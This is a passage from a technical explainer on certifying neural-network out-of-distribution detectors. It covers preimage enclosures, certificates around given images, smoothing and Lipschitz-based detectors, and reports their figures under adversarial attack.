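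This proves that the network rejects everything beyond 3.5. The enclosure also contains 0 and 3.4, which are far from both clusters. The network rejects both when run on them, but only a tighter enclosure can prove that it rejects all the inputs around them. Further passes lower the limit to 3.25, then 3.125, approaching 3, but a single interval that covers both clusters must also include the gap between them. If the verifier splits the domain at 0, one pass on each side gives [−3, −1] and [1, 3]. Together, these prove that the network accepts nothing more than 1 away from the nearer of −2 and 2.

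An enclosure can also extend far from the data because the network actually accepts inputs there. If training had used outliers only from the gap between the clusters, y₂ might have become the constant 1. The network would then accept x = 4, and running it once on that input would prove the fault.

A verifier can also avoid the maximum. The condition means that y₀ ≥ y₂ or y₁ ≥ y₂, so the accepted set is the union of two preimages, one for each familiar class. In the example, y₁ ≥ y₂ gives x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 3 in one pass, without a cut. However, each class needs its own set of intermediate bounds, which takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 classes.

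### Two clusters in the plane

Kotha and colleagues used this encoding for the two-input classifier mentioned earlier, which they trained on two clusters of points in the plane. They enclosed the inputs it accepts with 40 half-spaces. The network's last two layers have 3 and 2 neurons, which matches the encoding's three ReLUs and two outputs (the maximum and y₂), so the classifier itself probably has two hidden layers of 200 neurons.

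| Method | Input splitting | Approximation ratio | Share of the enclosure that the network rejects | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | none | 1.47 | 32% | 1,562 |
| INVPROP | none | 4.39 | 77% | 3.8 |
| INVPROP | four quadrants | 1.14 | 12% | 12.0 |

INVPROP with four branches gave a tighter enclosure of the preimage than exact optimisation and ran about 130 times faster. The preimage is not convex, and only the run with splitting could produce an enclosure smaller than its convex hull. For comparison, the convex hull of two discs of radius 1 with centres 3.05 apart has 1.47 times their combined area.

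The mixed-integer program could use the same four quadrants, and would then be at least as tight as INVPROP. The experiment therefore shows how much splitting helps and how quickly INVPROP can handle each piece, but it doesn't compare the two solvers on equal terms.

A ratio of 1.14 also doesn't measure how far the enclosure reaches, because a long thin spike adds little area. The reach is easy to check in the plane, since the point of a polytope farthest from a cluster's centre is always a corner, and each quadrant's polytope has at most 44 corners. If all the corners lie within a distance r of the centre, the network accepts nothing in that quadrant farther than r from the centre.

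The paper is a little unclear about which output set the experiment used. The main text describes the inputs for which max(y₀, y₁) is above y₂, while an appendix defines high confidence as a 90% probability of being familiar. The first condition is looser, because an input with a 90% probability must satisfy max(y₀, y₁) ≥ y₂ + 1.5. An enclosure of all inputs that meet the first condition therefore also contains those that meet the second.

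### Why this doesn't carry over to images

The demonstration had only two inputs, but an image can have hundreds of pixels. Evenly spread half-spaces are impractical with that many inputs, and even a perfect box would prove little. In handwritten digits, almost every central pixel is black in some images and white in others. The tightest box around the digits therefore allows those pixels to take any value, so it also contains images with random noise in the centre.

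Artificial outliers are also harder to choose for images. Random points in the plane fall all around the clusters, but random pixels almost always look like static, so a classifier could learn to reject static and still accept a photograph of a shoe. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) distinguishes "near" unfamiliar images, which show different things but look similar to the training data, from "far" ones, which also differ in style. Far images are usually easier to detect.

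"Far from the data" is hard to define for images. Brightening every pixel of a 784-pixel image of a digit by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.8, and turning a 3 × 3 patch from black to white moves it 3.0. The brightened image still shows the same digit, but the patch might turn it into another digit or into no digit at all.

Distance from the training data can be a poor measure of unfamiliarity even when it is well defined. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a prediction problem in which the correct answers repeat periodically, so the training data determine the answers to some distant queries. Those queries were farther from the data on average (1.16) than queries whose answers were undetermined (0.82). A detector that rejects distant inputs would therefore tend to reject queries whose answers the data determine. A proof that a classifier accepts nothing far from the training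 data is useful only if distance matches what the user means by unfamiliar.

### Certificates around given images

Most certified detectors only prove that no small change to a given unfamiliar image can make the classifier confident. This is a forward problem with a small input region, so it can scale to images, but the proofs don't cover the space between the tested images.

Meinke and colleagues add a small second network that estimates the probability p that an image is familiar. For K classes, the combined system gives class k the probability

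p × (the classifier's probability for k) + (1 − p)/K.

The classifier's probability is at most 1, so with ten classes, if p is at most 0.2 throughout a small box around an image, the confidence there is at most 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28. Only the small network has to be easy to verify, so the main classifier can have any architecture. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the system's accuracy was 95.0%, the same as after ordinary training. An earlier method that verified the classifier itself reached about 87%.

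Detection was measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. The table shows results for a classifier of nine types of animal, with each pixel of an unfamiliar image allowed to change by up to 0.01.

| Unfamiliar images | AUC without changes | Proven AUC after the worst changes | AUC under the best attack found | Same attack test, outlier training alone |
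|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% | 58.0% | 0.2% |
| Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.4% | 67.9% | 0.4% |
| Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 1.8% |

The last column shows that a detector can score very well on unchanged images and fail almost completely under attack. The proven figures are much better but still modest, since random scores would give 50%. They are within half a percentage point of the figures measured under attack, so a tighter verifier could raise them very little. The remaining weakness is in the trained networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the proven AUC was only 9% to 22.5%. Meinke and colleagues also found that no current method could prove a useful limit on the share of altered outliers that get past a fixed threshold, a guarantee that a deployed detector needs.

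Their design also removes the overconfidence at infinity. The small network's last layer has only negative weights. Far out along a straight line, each ReLU output that feeds this layer either stays constant or grows without limit. If at least one grows, p falls towards 0 and the confidence towards 1/K. This guarantee is weak for images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and the theorem doesn't give a distance by which the confidence must have fallen.

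Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, extend such proofs to networks with random weights and to random noise in the input. The proof must show that the average confidence stays low for every noise distribution in a given set. Their method replaces the numerical multipliers of the dual problem with functions. If the functions are linear and nothing is random, the method reduces to the dual of the triangle linear program.

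For a network with 11.8 million neurons, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images from CIFAR-100, the proven lower bound on the AUC under pixel changes of up to 0.001 rose from 0 to 29.5%. The best attack reduced the AUC to 67.4%, so the true worst case could be anywhere between the two.

They tested random noise on a smaller digit classifier, with changes of up to 0.04 per pixel. The proven AUC was 5.4% when they used only that limit, and 23.2% when they also used the shape of the noise and its independence from pixel to pixel. The higher figure applies to sensor noise, but not to an attacker who changes many pixels together.

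### Newer detectors

Smoothing gives certificates for networks that are too large for bound propagation. The detector averages its score over many noisy copies of the input, which limits how much a small change to the input can alter the average. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) adds a denoising step and certifies detection within a given distance of an input, for any architecture and without retraining. However, the noise has to be weak, because strong noise can hide the defects the detector is meant to find, as *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) reports.

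Stoica and colleagues use the median score of the noisy copies and measure how much the scores vary, since they vary more for unfamiliar images. Their detector beat earlier ones by up to 40 AUC points under attack. They tested only some attacks, so a stronger one might still succeed.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) instead uses a detector whose score can change by at most the distance that the input moves. If an input scores 0.5 below the threshold, the detector must also reject everything within a distance of 0.5, so less familiar inputs have larger certified regions. Covering a plane with these regions could prove much the same thing as a preimage enclosure, but the number of regions needed grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

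A certified limit on how quickly a detector's output can change as its input changes can reduce accuracy. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) describes a detector for tables of numbers that learns explicit intervals for normal values. Adding such a limit lowered the detector's average AUC from 0.908 to 0.851.

A certificate that limits one kind of error may not limit the other. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) studies a detector that keeps learning from the inputs it receives, with a certificate that limits how often it rejects familiar inputs. In one test, an attacker moved each outlier part of the way towards its nearest familiar example. Rejections of familiar inputs stayed within the certified limit throughout, but the share of outliers detected fell from 61.5% with no movement to 21.6% at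 a quarter of the way and 4.1% at halfway. An over-approximation of the accepted inputs covers this second error, accepting unfamiliar inputs.
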